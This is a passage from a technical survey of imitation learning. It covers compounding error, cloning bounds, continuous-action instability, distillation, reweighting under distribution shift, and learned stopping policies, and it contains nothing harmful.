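DAgger requires an expert who can say what to do in the states the learner reaches, which is often impractical. A person may find it hard to say how they would steer at each moment while someone else drives. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* therefore examines when recordings of the expert are enough, and distinguishes three regimes, assuming unlimited data.

In the easy regime, the expert is realizable. Cloning can reduce its error rate to zero, so no errors remain to compound.

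In the hard regime, the expert is not realizable and never visits some of the states that the learner reaches, so the density ratio between the learner's and the expert's states is infinite. Some error is unavoidable and the recordings don't show how to recover from it, so the quadratic growth can occur unless the learner can consult the expert.

The "Goldilocks" regime lies between these. The expert is not realizable, but it visits every state often enough that no state is more than C times as common for the learner as for the expert. The clone's error rate in its own states is then at most C·ε, so its extra cost is at most u·T·C·ε. In the 100-step example with u = 1 and C = 5, the bound is 5 wrong steps. The paper proposes a family of methods called ALICE, which use the recordings and a simulator to correct for the density ratio. They can remove the factor C without new answers from the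 expert.

These regimes help explain why cloning's reputation varies so much. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* finds that the popular benchmarks, including those of Ho and Ermon, are in the easy regime, and that cloning does very well on them if the learner's policy is flexible enough. Real driving systems have repeatedly suffered from compounding error, so success on those benchmarks is weak evidence that cloning avoids it.

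### Braking because the car was already braking

In driving, a clone can also appear to mistake a correlation for a cause. A human driver who is braking usually keeps braking a moment later, so the previous action predicts the current one very well. A clone that receives the previous action as input may learn to repeat it, so that if it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking.

Suppose the expert switches between braking and accelerating in 2% of steps. A policy that always repeats the previous action agrees with the expert in the other 98% of recorded steps, and all its errors occur where the expert made a new decision. When the policy controls the car, it never switches actions, so a car that starts at a standstill with the brake on never moves.

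De Haan and colleagues (2019) observed that giving a policy more information, such as its past actions, can make it perform worse. They attributed this to causal misidentification, in which the learner mistakes something correlated with the expert's action for its cause. They proposed intervening to find the true causes.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* attributes the problem to covariate shift caused by feedback. In the experiments it examined, the learner could observe all the relevant variables, so no hidden variable distorted the link between inputs and actions. If the policy class can represent the expert's rule and the data cover every situation, enough recordings will lead the learner to that rule, including when to stop braking. With limited data or too simple a policy, the remaining errors are concentrated in situations where the previous action is a misleading guide to the next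 one. Because the policy chose that previous action itself, one error makes another more likely.

If feedback is the cause, more varied data or training in the learner's own states should help, and the learner need not work out which inputs cause the expert's actions. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* agrees with de Haan and colleagues about cases with truly hidden variables. In those cases, a clone can fail even with unlimited data, as in the previous section, where a learner treated its own past actions as an informed expert's choices.

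### Cloning without a penalty for long tasks

The quadratic bound assumes a fixed error rate ε and doesn't account for how many recordings the learner needed to reach it. Foster and colleagues (2024) analysed the error rate and the number of recordings together and found that the resulting bound may not depend on the length of the task. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate the result for cloning with log loss, the usual loss for discrete actions.

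The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on the policy. Minimising the log loss therefore selects the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most likely, which is maximum likelihood with each trajectory as one observation. The squared Hellinger distance measures how much two distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the expert is one of |Π| candidate policies and the learner has n recorded trajectories, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's trajectory distributions is of order log|Π|/n.

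If the expert is deterministic and the total reward in an episode is at most R, the clone's loss of reward is at most a constant times

R · log|Π| / n.

For a stochastic expert, the corresponding bound is R·√(log|Π|/n). Neither formula contains the number of steps. A language model solving a mathematics problem may earn a reward of 1 for a correct final answer however long the solution, so R stays at 1.

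This is consistent with the quadratic bound because the error rate per step falls as episodes get longer. In a task with T steps, n recordings contain n·T examples of the expert's decisions. If the probability of leaving the expert's path somewhere in an episode is about log|Π|/n, the average error rate per step is about log|Π|/(n·T). Multiplying this by T² gives T·log|Π|/n, which is the new bound with R = T. A clone with a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps makes a mistake in 63% of episodes. By this result, lowering that share would take more recordings or a smaller set of candidate policies.

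Episode length T can still matter indirectly. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no method can avoid a factor of T², even if it can query the expert during training. There, the expert may follow a different rule at every step, so log|Π| grows in proportion to T. If the total reward can too, their product again contains T². Using the same rule at every step removes the factor of T from log|Π|, and a fixed limit on total reward removes the other.

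Sriraman and colleagues note that, in this setting, cloning is also optimal in the worst case, even compared with methods that can consult the expert. Yet engineers often find that on-policy training works better. When it does, one of the assumptions may have failed, or the task may be easier than the worst case in a way that makes interaction useful.

### Continuous actions

Log loss gives these guarantees when the learner can reproduce the expert's actions exactly most of the time. The learner can do this when there are only a few discrete actions, but a predicted continuous action, such as a steering angle, will almost always differ slightly from the expert's. Performance then depends on how large the differences are and whether the environment makes them grow.

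*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is exponentially stable both by itself and under the expert's control. Exponential stability means that the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially fast.

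A stable system can become unstable when a policy reacts to its state. Suppose a vehicle's distance from its path halves at every step if the policy does nothing. A policy that adds 0.7 times the current distance makes it grow by a factor of 1.2 per step instead, so after 20 steps the distance is about 38 times as large. If the controls worked in the opposite direction, the same reaction would multiply the distance by −0.2 and bring the vehicle back quickly. Recordings in which the vehicle never leaves the path don't show which way the controls work off the path.

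The proof uses two environments, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own environment stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner doesn't have enough data to tell which environment it is in. Doing nothing would be stable in both environments, but it would imitate either expert poorly. Any smooth policy the learner picks will either imitate badly or let small errors grow exponentially in one of the two environments.

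The result covers any method that learns only from expert data, including offline reinforcement learning, if it produces a smooth policy whose randomness doesn't depend on the state. Other kinds of policies can avoid this. In a simulation of one of the difficult systems, the errors of ordinary cloning compounded badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, did better, especially when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. But taking no action, or acting at random, eventually beat every learned policy, because their errors did not accumulate.

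Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain why committing to a chunk of several actions helps. The policy does not react to the state during a chunk, so the system's own stability reduces any deviation. In the vehicle example, suppose the policy makes its mistaken correction only at the first of every four steps and does nothing at the other three. The distance grows by a factor of 1.2 and then halves three times, leaving 15% of the original distance. Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the environment is stable without feedback. Many robots meet this condition because a low-level controller steers the arm towards the position the policy outputs.

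Action chunks don't solve the problem if the environment isn't stable by itself. Simchowitz and colleagues show that in some such environments, no method can avoid exponential growth in error using ordinary expert recordings alone. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding random noise to the expert's actions during some of the recordings is enough to avoid this growth, provided the expert can recover from small disturbances. The noise pushes the system slightly off the path, so the recordings include the expert's return to it.

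The expert can provide examples of recovery without seeing the learner's mistakes. On a simulated running task, adding enough noise to the expert's actions worked about as well as more complicated methods that collect data over several rounds. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger, an on-policy method, sometimes did worse, partly because its poor early policies led to unhelpful states.

Another approach is to round continuous actions to a finite set, as many robot policies built on language-model architectures do. Log loss then applies, but rounding introduces an error that more data can't remove. Cao and Xie (2026) prove in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the harm from rounding grows only polynomially with task length if the dynamics are stable and the rounded policy is smooth in a probabilistic sense. They also show that a learned rounding scheme can have a small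 average error on the expert's data and still lead to large losses. Dividing each action into simple bins is safer in this respect.

### Experts that the learner cannot reproduce

When no available policy fully reproduces the expert's behavior, the learner has to choose between policies that make different errors. Recordings of the expert can lead it to choose the wrong policy, no matter how many recordings there are.

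Suppose a car is either in the centre of its lane or at the edge. A mistake in the centre takes it to the edge, and a correct action at the edge brings it back. The expert never leaves the centre. Only two policies are available:

| Policy | Error rate in centre | Error rate at edge | Expected wrong steps in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 0.5% | 100% | 22 |
| Robust | 1% | 10% | 1.1 |

Cloning picks the precise policy because every recorded state is in the centre. When DAgger runs that policy, the car is at the edge in about a fifth of the steps. The precise policy errs on 22% of the states DAgger collects and the robust policy on 3%, so DAgger switches to the robust one. This resembles the racing game, where a linear function of the pixels was probably too simple to reproduce a human driver and more laps did not help.

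*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies how much such a limitation can worsen imitation. In the worst case, computationally efficient methods that learn from recorded sequences may produce trajectories whose squared Hellinger distance from the expert's is larger than the closest policy's by a factor of order T. The paper leaves open whether methods that interact with the expert can avoid this factor in general. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies interactive methods for this setting, including which states a learner should practise from.

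*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) argues that the factor results from the choice of distance. The paper uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between whole sequences, the quantity that log loss minimises. This divergence equals the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the expert's histories. By this measure, cloning comes within a constant factor of the best available policy, whatever the sequence length T. The error from limited data then has an unavoidable factor of T, but more recordings can reduce that error.

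Longer tasks can still lead to larger losses under this result, because the best available policy's total divergence from the expert can grow with length. If the divergence is 0.001 at every step, the total is 0.1 over 100 steps and 1 over 1,000. When total rewards lie between 0 and 1, a standard inequality then limits the loss of reward to 0.22 for the shorter task and 0.71 for the longer one. The result also does not help with the car. The robust policy diverges more from the expert on the recorded states, so a learner that minimises this divergence still chooses the precise policy.

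### Noisy experts and on-policy distillation

The self-distillation described in the previous section is a form of on-policy distillation. Usually, the teacher is a different model from the student and sees the same prompt, without any extra information. The method resembles DAgger, except that the teacher supplies probabilities over actions rather than a single action.

Sriraman and colleagues point out a puzzle. On-policy distillation often beats cloning the teacher's answers even when the two models have the same architecture. The student should then be able to reproduce the teacher, and tokens are discrete, so neither of the previous explanations applies. They suggest that the teacher is a noisy version of the expert that the student should match:

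π_η(a | s) = (1 − η)·π_E(a | s) + η·ν(a | s).

At each step, the teacher follows the clean expert π_E with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution ν. Cloning can still match the noisy teacher, but matching the clean expert from the noisy teacher's recordings alone is difficult.

They prove that a learner restricted to recordings may need a number of trajectories proportional to

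(1 − η)^−(T+2) · log|Π| / e,

where e is the acceptable loss of reward. The reason is that the teacher completes T steps without noise with probability only (1 − η)^T. In a long task, almost every recording has left the clean expert's path before the end, so the data contain little about the last steps of that path. With 10% noise, the factor (1 − η)^−(T+2) is about 46,000 for 100 steps and 1.7 billion for 200. If the noise is well below one error per episode, the factor stays small.

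A learner that can query the teacher follows its own path, which can be cleaner than the teacher's. The answers it receives there are still noisy, but the noise no longer determines which states it reaches. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, a few answers in similar situations are enough to show which action is intended. The required number of rounds grows with T² in general:

T² · log|Π| / (e² · (1 − η)²).

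If the expert is deterministic and the noise isn't too strong, a version of the method needs no factor of T, even if the learner doesn't know the noise level in advance.

In one variant of distillation, the student acts as it would in use, for example by always choosing its most likely token. The method adds noise to the student's probabilities only when comparing them with the teacher's, so that a student without noise can match a noisy teacher.

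Sriraman and colleagues tested this on adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the addition task, they used a teacher that was corrupted either never or 20% of the time. For GSM-8K, they made the teacher noisy by raising its temperature from 1 to 4, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Their method was competitive with cloning and ordinary distillation when there was little noise, and did much better than both when there was a lot.

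The tests used a temperature of 4, far above normal use, so they show that noise can produce the advantage but not that it explains the advantage with ordinary teachers. The theory also assumes that the noise makes the teacher worse. If some of a teacher's variety is useful, removing it may make the student worse.

### Software agents that drift from their teacher

Language-model agents are a practical test of these ideas because they act over many steps and often learn by cloning a stronger model. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, studied agents that fix software bugs by reading files, editing them and running tests, sometimes for 80 turns. An agent's input at each turn includes everything it has written and done so far, so an early mistake stays in the input even if the agent later undoes its effect on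 the code.

Lauffer and colleagues measured the shift between student and expert by converting the agents' trajectories to vectors and comparing them. The shift grew over the course of a trajectory, as it would if errors compounded. The distance between vectors doesn't show whether a difference is harmful, though, because two agents can reach the same fix by different routes.

Their remedy is to let the student start and the expert finish. They generate each training example as follows:

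1. The student works on the bug for a random number of turns, between 0 and 30.
2. The expert takes over, with the history rewritten in its own format. It receives no notice that another model took the earlier steps.
3. If the final code passes all the tests, the example is kept for training, after a filter for repetitive behaviour.
4. The student trains only on the expert's turns.

In one case, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the expert found and fixed it. The student can learn from this example how to continue after a poor start. DAgger would ask the expert for a single action in each of the student's states, which leaves no finished attempt to test. Letting the expert finish makes testing possible but loses DAgger's guarantee, because the expert's actions produce the states after the handover.

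On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, Lauffer and colleagues report relative improvements over ordinary cloning of 14% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 32 billion. They also compared their models with SWE-smith, earlier models trained by cloning:

| Model | Training examples | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, with corrections | 8,943 | 20.8% |
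| 7 billion, SWE-smith, as its developers reported | 5,016 | 15.2% |
| 32 billion, with corrections | 4,961 | 40.0% |
| 32 billion, SWE-smith, rerun by Lauffer and colleagues | 5,016 | 36.4% |
| 32 billion, SWE-smith, as its developers reported | 5,016 | 40.2% |

The larger model's advantage in the table depends on which SWE-smith score is right, and the smaller model was trained on more examples. The controlled comparisons with cloning are therefore better evidence for the method than the table.

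Lauffer and colleagues also trained students on attempts the students had completed entirely by themselves. This could make the students much worse, even when every attempt passed the tests, because some attempts contained long loops of nearly identical actions. The states a student reaches are useful for training when paired with the expert's actions, but training on the student's own actions may only reinforce its bad behavior.

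### More data or a different kind of data

More expert data can reduce compounding error, but it may not fix the failure caused by unrecorded contexts. If the expert is deterministic and realizable, the actions are discrete and the recordings are free of noise, doubling the number of recordings halves the bound on the reward lost by imitating the expert. In the earlier task with two contexts and two opposite policies, both policies fit the data no matter how many recordings there are.

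Consulting the expert at deployment can help with both problems. If the learner sees the context at that point, each answer shows what the expert does in that context, which the recordings did not show. In the task with two opposite policies, a single answer from a deterministic expert would show which policy the expert follows.

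## Coverage, reweighting and worst-case training

A learner often has no expert to consult at deployment, only a fixed set of recordings. Their usefulness then depends on how well they cover the situations the learner will meet. The density ratio measures this coverage.

If the recordings include contexts, the density ratio of a policy π at deployment to the data is

(ρ_o(x) · d_π(s,a | x)) / (ρ_e(x) · d_πE(s,a | x)).

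For the expert's own policy, the two occupancies cancel, leaving ρ_o(x)/ρ_e(x). A context shift therefore multiplies the frequency of everything the expert does in a given context by the same factor. In the fully shifted patient mix for the dressing robot, the largest factor is 4, for patients with limited movement.

Let C be the largest ratio, over all situations, of how often the expert would meet a situation at deployment to how often it occurs in the expert's recorded data. As in the "Goldilocks" regime, the clone's error rate on the situations the expert would meet at deployment is then at most C times its error rate on the recorded ones. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) uses this step throughout. The clone can make further errors if its own actions lead it to situations the expert would not meet.

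### Covering one good policy

Offline reinforcement learning learns from recorded transitions that include rewards. Many of its guarantees require the data to cover every policy the learner might choose, which can be impossible. Jiang and Xie give the example of a task that branches like a tree. With two actions at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 paths, and whatever the data, at least one path has a density ratio of at least 1,024.

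In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) require the data to cover only one good policy. They write C* for the largest density ratio of an optimal policy to the data. Their method is pessimistic, meaning it lowers its value estimates for actions with few examples in the data.

Suppose one of ten actions appears 900 times with an average reward of 0.5, and another appears once with a reward of 1. A learner that compares only the averages picks the second. A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty of √(ln(20/δ)/(2n)) from each average, where n is the number of examples and δ is the accepted probability of error. With δ = 1%, the scores become 0.44 and −0.95, so it picks the first.

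The loss from this rule depends only on how well the data cover the best action. If every lower estimate is valid, the chosen action is worth at least its lower estimate, which is at least as high as the best action's. The learner therefore loses at most the difference between the best action's true value and its lower estimate.

In a task with S states, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a pessimistic method comes within ε of the optimal value after a number of transitions of order

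S · C* / ((1 − γ)³ · ε²),

up to logarithmic factors. Values here can be as high as 1/(1 − γ). No method can do better in the worst case. The earlier bound from Rashidinejad and colleagues was larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ = 0.9.

Expert data can be more useful than these bounds suggest. Suppose a one-step task has S contexts, and an optimal, deterministic expert acts in n recorded episodes. A learner that copies the expert in every recorded context loses reward only in contexts that are missing from the data. The probability that context x is missing is (1 − ρ_e(x))ⁿ, so with rewards between 0 and 1, the expected loss at deployment is at most

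Σ_x ρ_o(x) · (1 − ρ_e(x))ⁿ ≤ C · Σ_x ρ_e(x) · (1 − ρ_e(x))ⁿ ≤ C · S / (e·n),

where e is about 2.718. With four contexts, C = 4 and 1,000 episodes, the limit is 0.006. For one-step tasks with contexts, the bound that Rashidinejad and colleagues prove is √(S·(C* − 1)/n) + S/n, ignoring constants and logarithms, or about 0.11 for the same numbers. Their bound also has to allow for data with many wrong actions, whereas a context shift leaves every recorded action right.

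Imitation has a similar advantage in a task with a single state. If the best action makes up 80% of 100 recordings on average, picking the most common action has an expected loss below one in a billion, while the pessimistic method's guarantee is of order 0.1. But if the best action makes up less than half of the data, picking the most common action can fail completely.

### Why expert data cover little else

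A deterministic expert's recordings contain only one action for each state and context, so any policy that acts differently has an infinite density ratio. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. Adding rewards to the recordings would not help the learner find a better action than the expert's. If a carer always moves slowly with patients who have a tremor, the learner can't tell from the records whether moving faster would be better.

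Data from a system that sometimes acts at random cover more policies. Jiang and Xie note that engineers often add a little randomness to one-step decision systems so the logs will be useful later.

A suitable assumption about the form of the rewards and dynamics can also make up for some missing coverage. If a reward is known to be a linear function of speed, examples at two speeds determine it at every other speed. Jiang and Xie describe coverage measures for linear models that can stay finite even when the density ratio is infinite.

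Covering the best policy may not be enough in large problems, where a learner can't treat each state separately and has to approximate action values with a family of functions. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) construct a task in which the optimal policy's density ratio is at most 2 and the family has only four functions, including the correct one. The agent first chooses between two actions with almost the same immediate reward. The better action leads through a large group of intermediate states to a final state where the recorded action is right. The other leads through a second group to a final state where the data never show the right action.

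The learner rarely sees the same intermediate state twice, so it can't tell which first action leads to which final state. It can distinguish the first actions by their immediate rewards, but this takes on the order of 10,000 samples if the rewards differ by only 0.01 on average.

Further assumptions can restore a guarantee. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability*, Chen and Jiang (2022) assume that the best action is better than the others by a clear margin, and that the learner's functions include both the right values and the right density ratio. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) also relies on the learner's functions including the right density ratio.

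### The price of reweighting

Importance weighting weights each recorded example by its density ratio, so that the weighted average over the data estimates the average at deployment. As in the braking example, this can help a policy that is too simple to be right in every context. But it makes the estimate noisier, because a few examples with large weights count for more than the rest.

If the examples are independent and equally noisy, a weighted average of n examples with weights w_i is as precise as a plain average of

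n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

examples. This number is the effective sample size. Since density ratios average 1 over the data, it is about n divided by the average squared weight.

Suppose a room makes up 8.9% of an expert's visits but 40% of the recordings, and the other rooms keep their relative shares. Recordings from that room need a weight of 0.089/0.4 = 0.22, and the others need 0.911/0.6 = 1.52. The average squared weight is 0.4 · 0.22² + 0.6 · 1.52² = 1.40, so the effective sample size is 71% of the nominal size. Correcting this large distortion reduces the effective sample size by less than a third because no example needs a large weight.

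Reweighting works less well when situations common at deployment are rare in the data. The table shows this for the dressing robot's patients, with weights based on impairment alone.

| Share of recorded patients from the shifted mix | Largest weight | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 90% |
| 80% | 2.5 | 55% |
| 100% | 4 | 38% |

Correcting for more features shrinks the effective sample further. The share of men also differs between the two mixes, at 80% and 30%. If sex and impairment are independent within each mix, correcting for both in the last row reduces the effective sample to 15%.

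The average squared density ratio is one of the coverage measures that Jiang and Xie describe. It never exceeds C, so the effective sample size is at least 1/C of the nominal sample size.

Weights for a sequence of actions can be far more extreme than weights for contexts, because they compound over steps. The basic method for estimating a new policy's value from old trajectories weights each trajectory by a product of ratios, one per step, each dividing the new policy's probability of the action taken by the old policy's. If the old policy chose between two actions uniformly at random, a deterministic new policy matches on average only one in 2^H trajectories of H steps. With 20 steps, about one trajectory in a million matches, and its weight is about a million.

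### Finding the weights

To correct for context shift by reweighting, a learner needs the contexts of the recordings and a sample of contexts from deployment. The deployment sample doesn't need any expert actions, so a hospital could use its admission records. When contexts fall into a few groups, each group's weight is its share of deployment contexts divided by its share of recorded contexts. When contexts have many features, a classifier trained to distinguish deployment contexts from recorded ones can estimate the weights. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a context probability c of coming from deployment, the estimated density ratio, used as the weight, is c/(1 − c).

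Knowing how the data were recorded may be enough to correct sampling shift. In the example with the overrepresented room, a camera that ran 6.8 times as fast as the cameras elsewhere would produce the distortion. Dividing each recording's weight by its camera's rate would correct it.

If the deployment mix is unknown, a more flexible policy and more recordings of rare contexts reduce the need for weights. Knowing a limit on the shift can also help. Suppose a hospital knows only that no group of patients will be more than four times as common as in the data. In the worst case, the quarter of the data with the highest losses becomes four times as common and makes up the whole deployment mix. Training to minimise the average loss in that quarter therefore protects against every mix within the limit, although it may raise the average loss under the mix that occurs.

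### Recordings at the wrong frequencies

Sampling shift affects cloning and matching very differently. Suppose a robot starts in a hallway in 90% of episodes and in a storeroom in the other 10%. From the hallway, it can go to the goal or into the storeroom, and it then stays where it is. Nothing can leave the storeroom. The expert always goes from the hallway to the goal, but a fast camera makes the storeroom 60% of the recordings. With γ = 0.9, the occupancies are:

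| State and action | Expert | Recordings | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, towards goal | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Hallway, towards storeroom | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Goal | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Storeroom | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The last column shows the policy with the smallest total variation distance from the recordings. From the hallway, it enters the storeroom 56% of the time, although the expert never does, because this brings its time in the storeroom closer to the distorted figure in the recordings. Its distance from the recordings is 0.05, compared with 0.5 for the expert's policy. More recordings from the same cameras would not change this.

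In the hallway, a clone learns to go to the goal because every recording from there shows that action. The distortion matters only if data are scarce or the policy is too simple. With 50 independent recordings, for example, the chance that none come from the hallway is 13%, compared with 0.9% without the distortion.

Minimising some divergences rules out unrecorded actions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the learner to the data is infinite for any policy that enters the storeroom from the hallway, so minimising it would select the expert's policy here. But when these methods use approximations and limited data, the wrong frequencies can still influence which errors the policy makes.

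The flow constraint offers a way to find the right frequencies without knowing the cameras' rates. Every real occupancy measure satisfies it, and the recordings in the table do not. If the goal is reachable only from the hallway, the goal's occupancy must be nine times the hallway's, and the recorded figures still meet this condition. With nobody entering the storeroom from the hallway, the storeroom's occupancy must equal the 10% of episodes that start there, but the recorded figure is 60%.

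When the expert is deterministic and the recordings cover every state it visits, the recorded actions determine its policy. If the learner also knows the dynamics and the distribution of starting states, the flow constraint has exactly one solution, the expert's true occupancy. Dividing this occupancy by the recorded frequencies gives weights of 2.25 for the hallway and the goal and 0.17 for the storeroom. But in a large or continuous state space, the learner has to approximate the constraint, and many distributions may satisfy the approximation.

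### Training against the worst plausible distribution

Seo and colleagues first presented DrilDICE, a method for this situation, in 2024. Since the expert's true state distribution is unknown, the method trains the policy against the worst distribution in a set that should contain the true one. If it does, the policy's average loss under the true distribution can't exceed its loss under the worst one.

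The choice of set is important. If it included every distribution, the worst one would put all its weight on the single state where the policy does worst. DrilDICE therefore requires the distribution d to satisfy the flow constraint and penalises it for moving away from the data distribution d_D. For a given policy, it maximises

Σ_s d(s) · loss(s) − α · D(d ‖ d_D),

where loss(s) measures the difference between the policy's action and the expert's, D is a divergence and α sets the strength of the penalty. The policy is then trained to make this maximum as small as possible. With a very large α, the method would choose the valid distribution closest to the data, much as matching does.

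To enforce the flow constraint, the method learns a function m(s), a multiplier that it adjusts until the weighted data satisfy the constraint as closely as possible. For a recorded transition from s to s′, it computes

e = loss(s) + γ·m(s′) − m(s).

If D is half the χ² divergence, the weight of that transition is max(0, 1 + e/α). Training repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the policy's loss in each recorded state.
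2. Update m and calculate the weights.
3. Train the policy by cloning with those weights.

The method needs recorded next states but no further access to the environment. However, the penalty, the loss and the approximation of m all affect the weights, so the weights are not guaranteed to approach the true density ratios.

In the first experiment, an agent had to cross a grid of four rooms. Seo and colleagues distorted the data as in the earlier example, raising Room 3's share from 8.9% to 40%. The policies were linear functions of a limited set of features, so they could not reproduce the expert everywhere. Ordinary cloning chose the right action in 26 of the 27 states in Room 3 but did worse in the other rooms.

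Further experiments used simulated robots that walk or run. In one, 90% of the data for a two-legged walker came from states near a single point. In another, the time steps recorded from a hopping robot followed a Beta(5,5) distribution, which favours the middle of an episode. The table compares DrilDICE with cloning and two variants. One variant uses the worst distribution near the data without the flow constraint, and the other keeps the constraint but uses the best distribution. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 100.

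| Setting | Cloning | Worst case, no flow constraint | Best case, with flow constraint | DrilDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 3, all episodes | 88.5 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| Room 3, worst quarter of episodes | 55.3 | 55.9 | 76.8 | 80.2 |
| Walker, 90% of data near one point | 30.4 | 46.0 | 7.7 | 77.6 |
| Hopper, Beta(5,5) time steps | 27.7 | 23.2 | 14.1 | 25.6 |

The best-case variant did almost as well as DrilDICE in the four rooms, so that experiment gives little support for training against the worst case in particular. The walker experiment gives much stronger support, because the best-case variant failed there and the variant without the flow constraint gained far less than DrilDICE.

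DrilDICE had the highest average score in 28 of the 30 settings that rebalanced the simulated robots' data or varied which time steps were recorded. In the hopper setting above, it scored slightly below cloning and well below a matching method, which scored 38.7. With only five runs and standard errors of six or seven points, the difference from cloning could easily be due to chance. DrilDICE usually uses a smoothed form of total variation as its divergence. Switching to one based on χ² raised its hopper score to 40.2, but the smoothed total variation worked better in most other settings.

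Weights also can't make up for nearly absent data. On a third robot, which runs on two legs, DrilDICE scored 77.1 when most recordings came from early in the episode and 5.7 when most came from late in it. Cloning scored 72.7 and 2.4 in the same two cases. The robot probably has to learn how to start running from the early steps, whereas the later steps resemble one another.

### Stopping when the dynamics have changed

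Reweighting assumes that the data include the situations that matter. A driving policy trained on dry roads may do better to stop or hand control to a person when it meets ice. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study policies that can do this however much the dynamics at deployment differ from those in training.

The learner has recordings of the expert's states and actions from the training environment. From the deployment environment it has only the states that the expert visited, much as dashcam videos show where a car went but not how the driver steered. The policy must meet two conditions:

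- In the training environment, it stops in at most a small fraction ε of episodes.
- In the deployment environment, its expected cost before stopping exceeds the expert's cost over the same steps by at most ε.

A policy that always stops meets the second condition, and one that never stops meets the first.

For deterministic experts, the method starts with all the policies that agree with every recorded action. It chooses one to run and a small group of others, called validators, to check it. The policy acts as long as all the validators would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement. Using every consistent policy as a validator would be safer but could make the policy stop in almost any new state.

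By symmetry, a small group is enough. If K + 1 policies are drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the running policy, so the last one drawn disagrees before all the others with probability at most 1/(K + 1). Goel and colleagues use game theory to turn this into a guarantee for every policy that could be the expert. There is a way to draw groups of at most K validators so that, on average, the group stops too late on at most 1/K of the expert's deployment trajectories. Finding such groups requires the states from the deployment environment.

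With n trajectories of each kind and |Π| candidate policies, both the stopping rate in training and the extra cost, as a fraction of the highest possible total cost, are of order √(log|Π|/n). This bound doesn't depend on the length of the task, but its constants are large. With 1,000 candidate policies and 95% confidence, it takes about a million trajectories of each kind to guarantee that both quantities are at most 10%.

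The experiments used only 30 expert demonstrations and an approximate version of the method. When the policy stopped, the expert took over. Goel and colleagues set the stopping threshold using only the training environment, aiming for handovers in at most 5% of episodes there. They then measured what share of the gap between the original policy and the expert was closed by handovers at deployment.

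| Task | Change at deployment | Gap closed | Handovers in training environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

Some of this success is easy to achieve, because a policy that handed over at the first step of every deployment episode would close the whole gap. The method doesn't limit how often the policy stops at deployment, and after a large shift it may stop in nearly every episode. Choosing the validators carefully made a clear difference only for the pendulum. With handovers in 5% of training episodes, the carefully chosen group left 0.2% of the gap, compared with 27% for a randomly chosen group. In the other tasks, random groups did about as well.

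Stopping helps less when a shift causes trouble without first producing unfamiliar states. With the walker's torque cut to 60% instead of 40%, or with wind, the method closed only 11% to 14% of the gap. After a single shove at the start of an episode, it closed none of the gap, because the later states resembled those in training. In a version of Space Invaders with a different expert, handing over late was worse than never handing over, because the expert could no longer recover.
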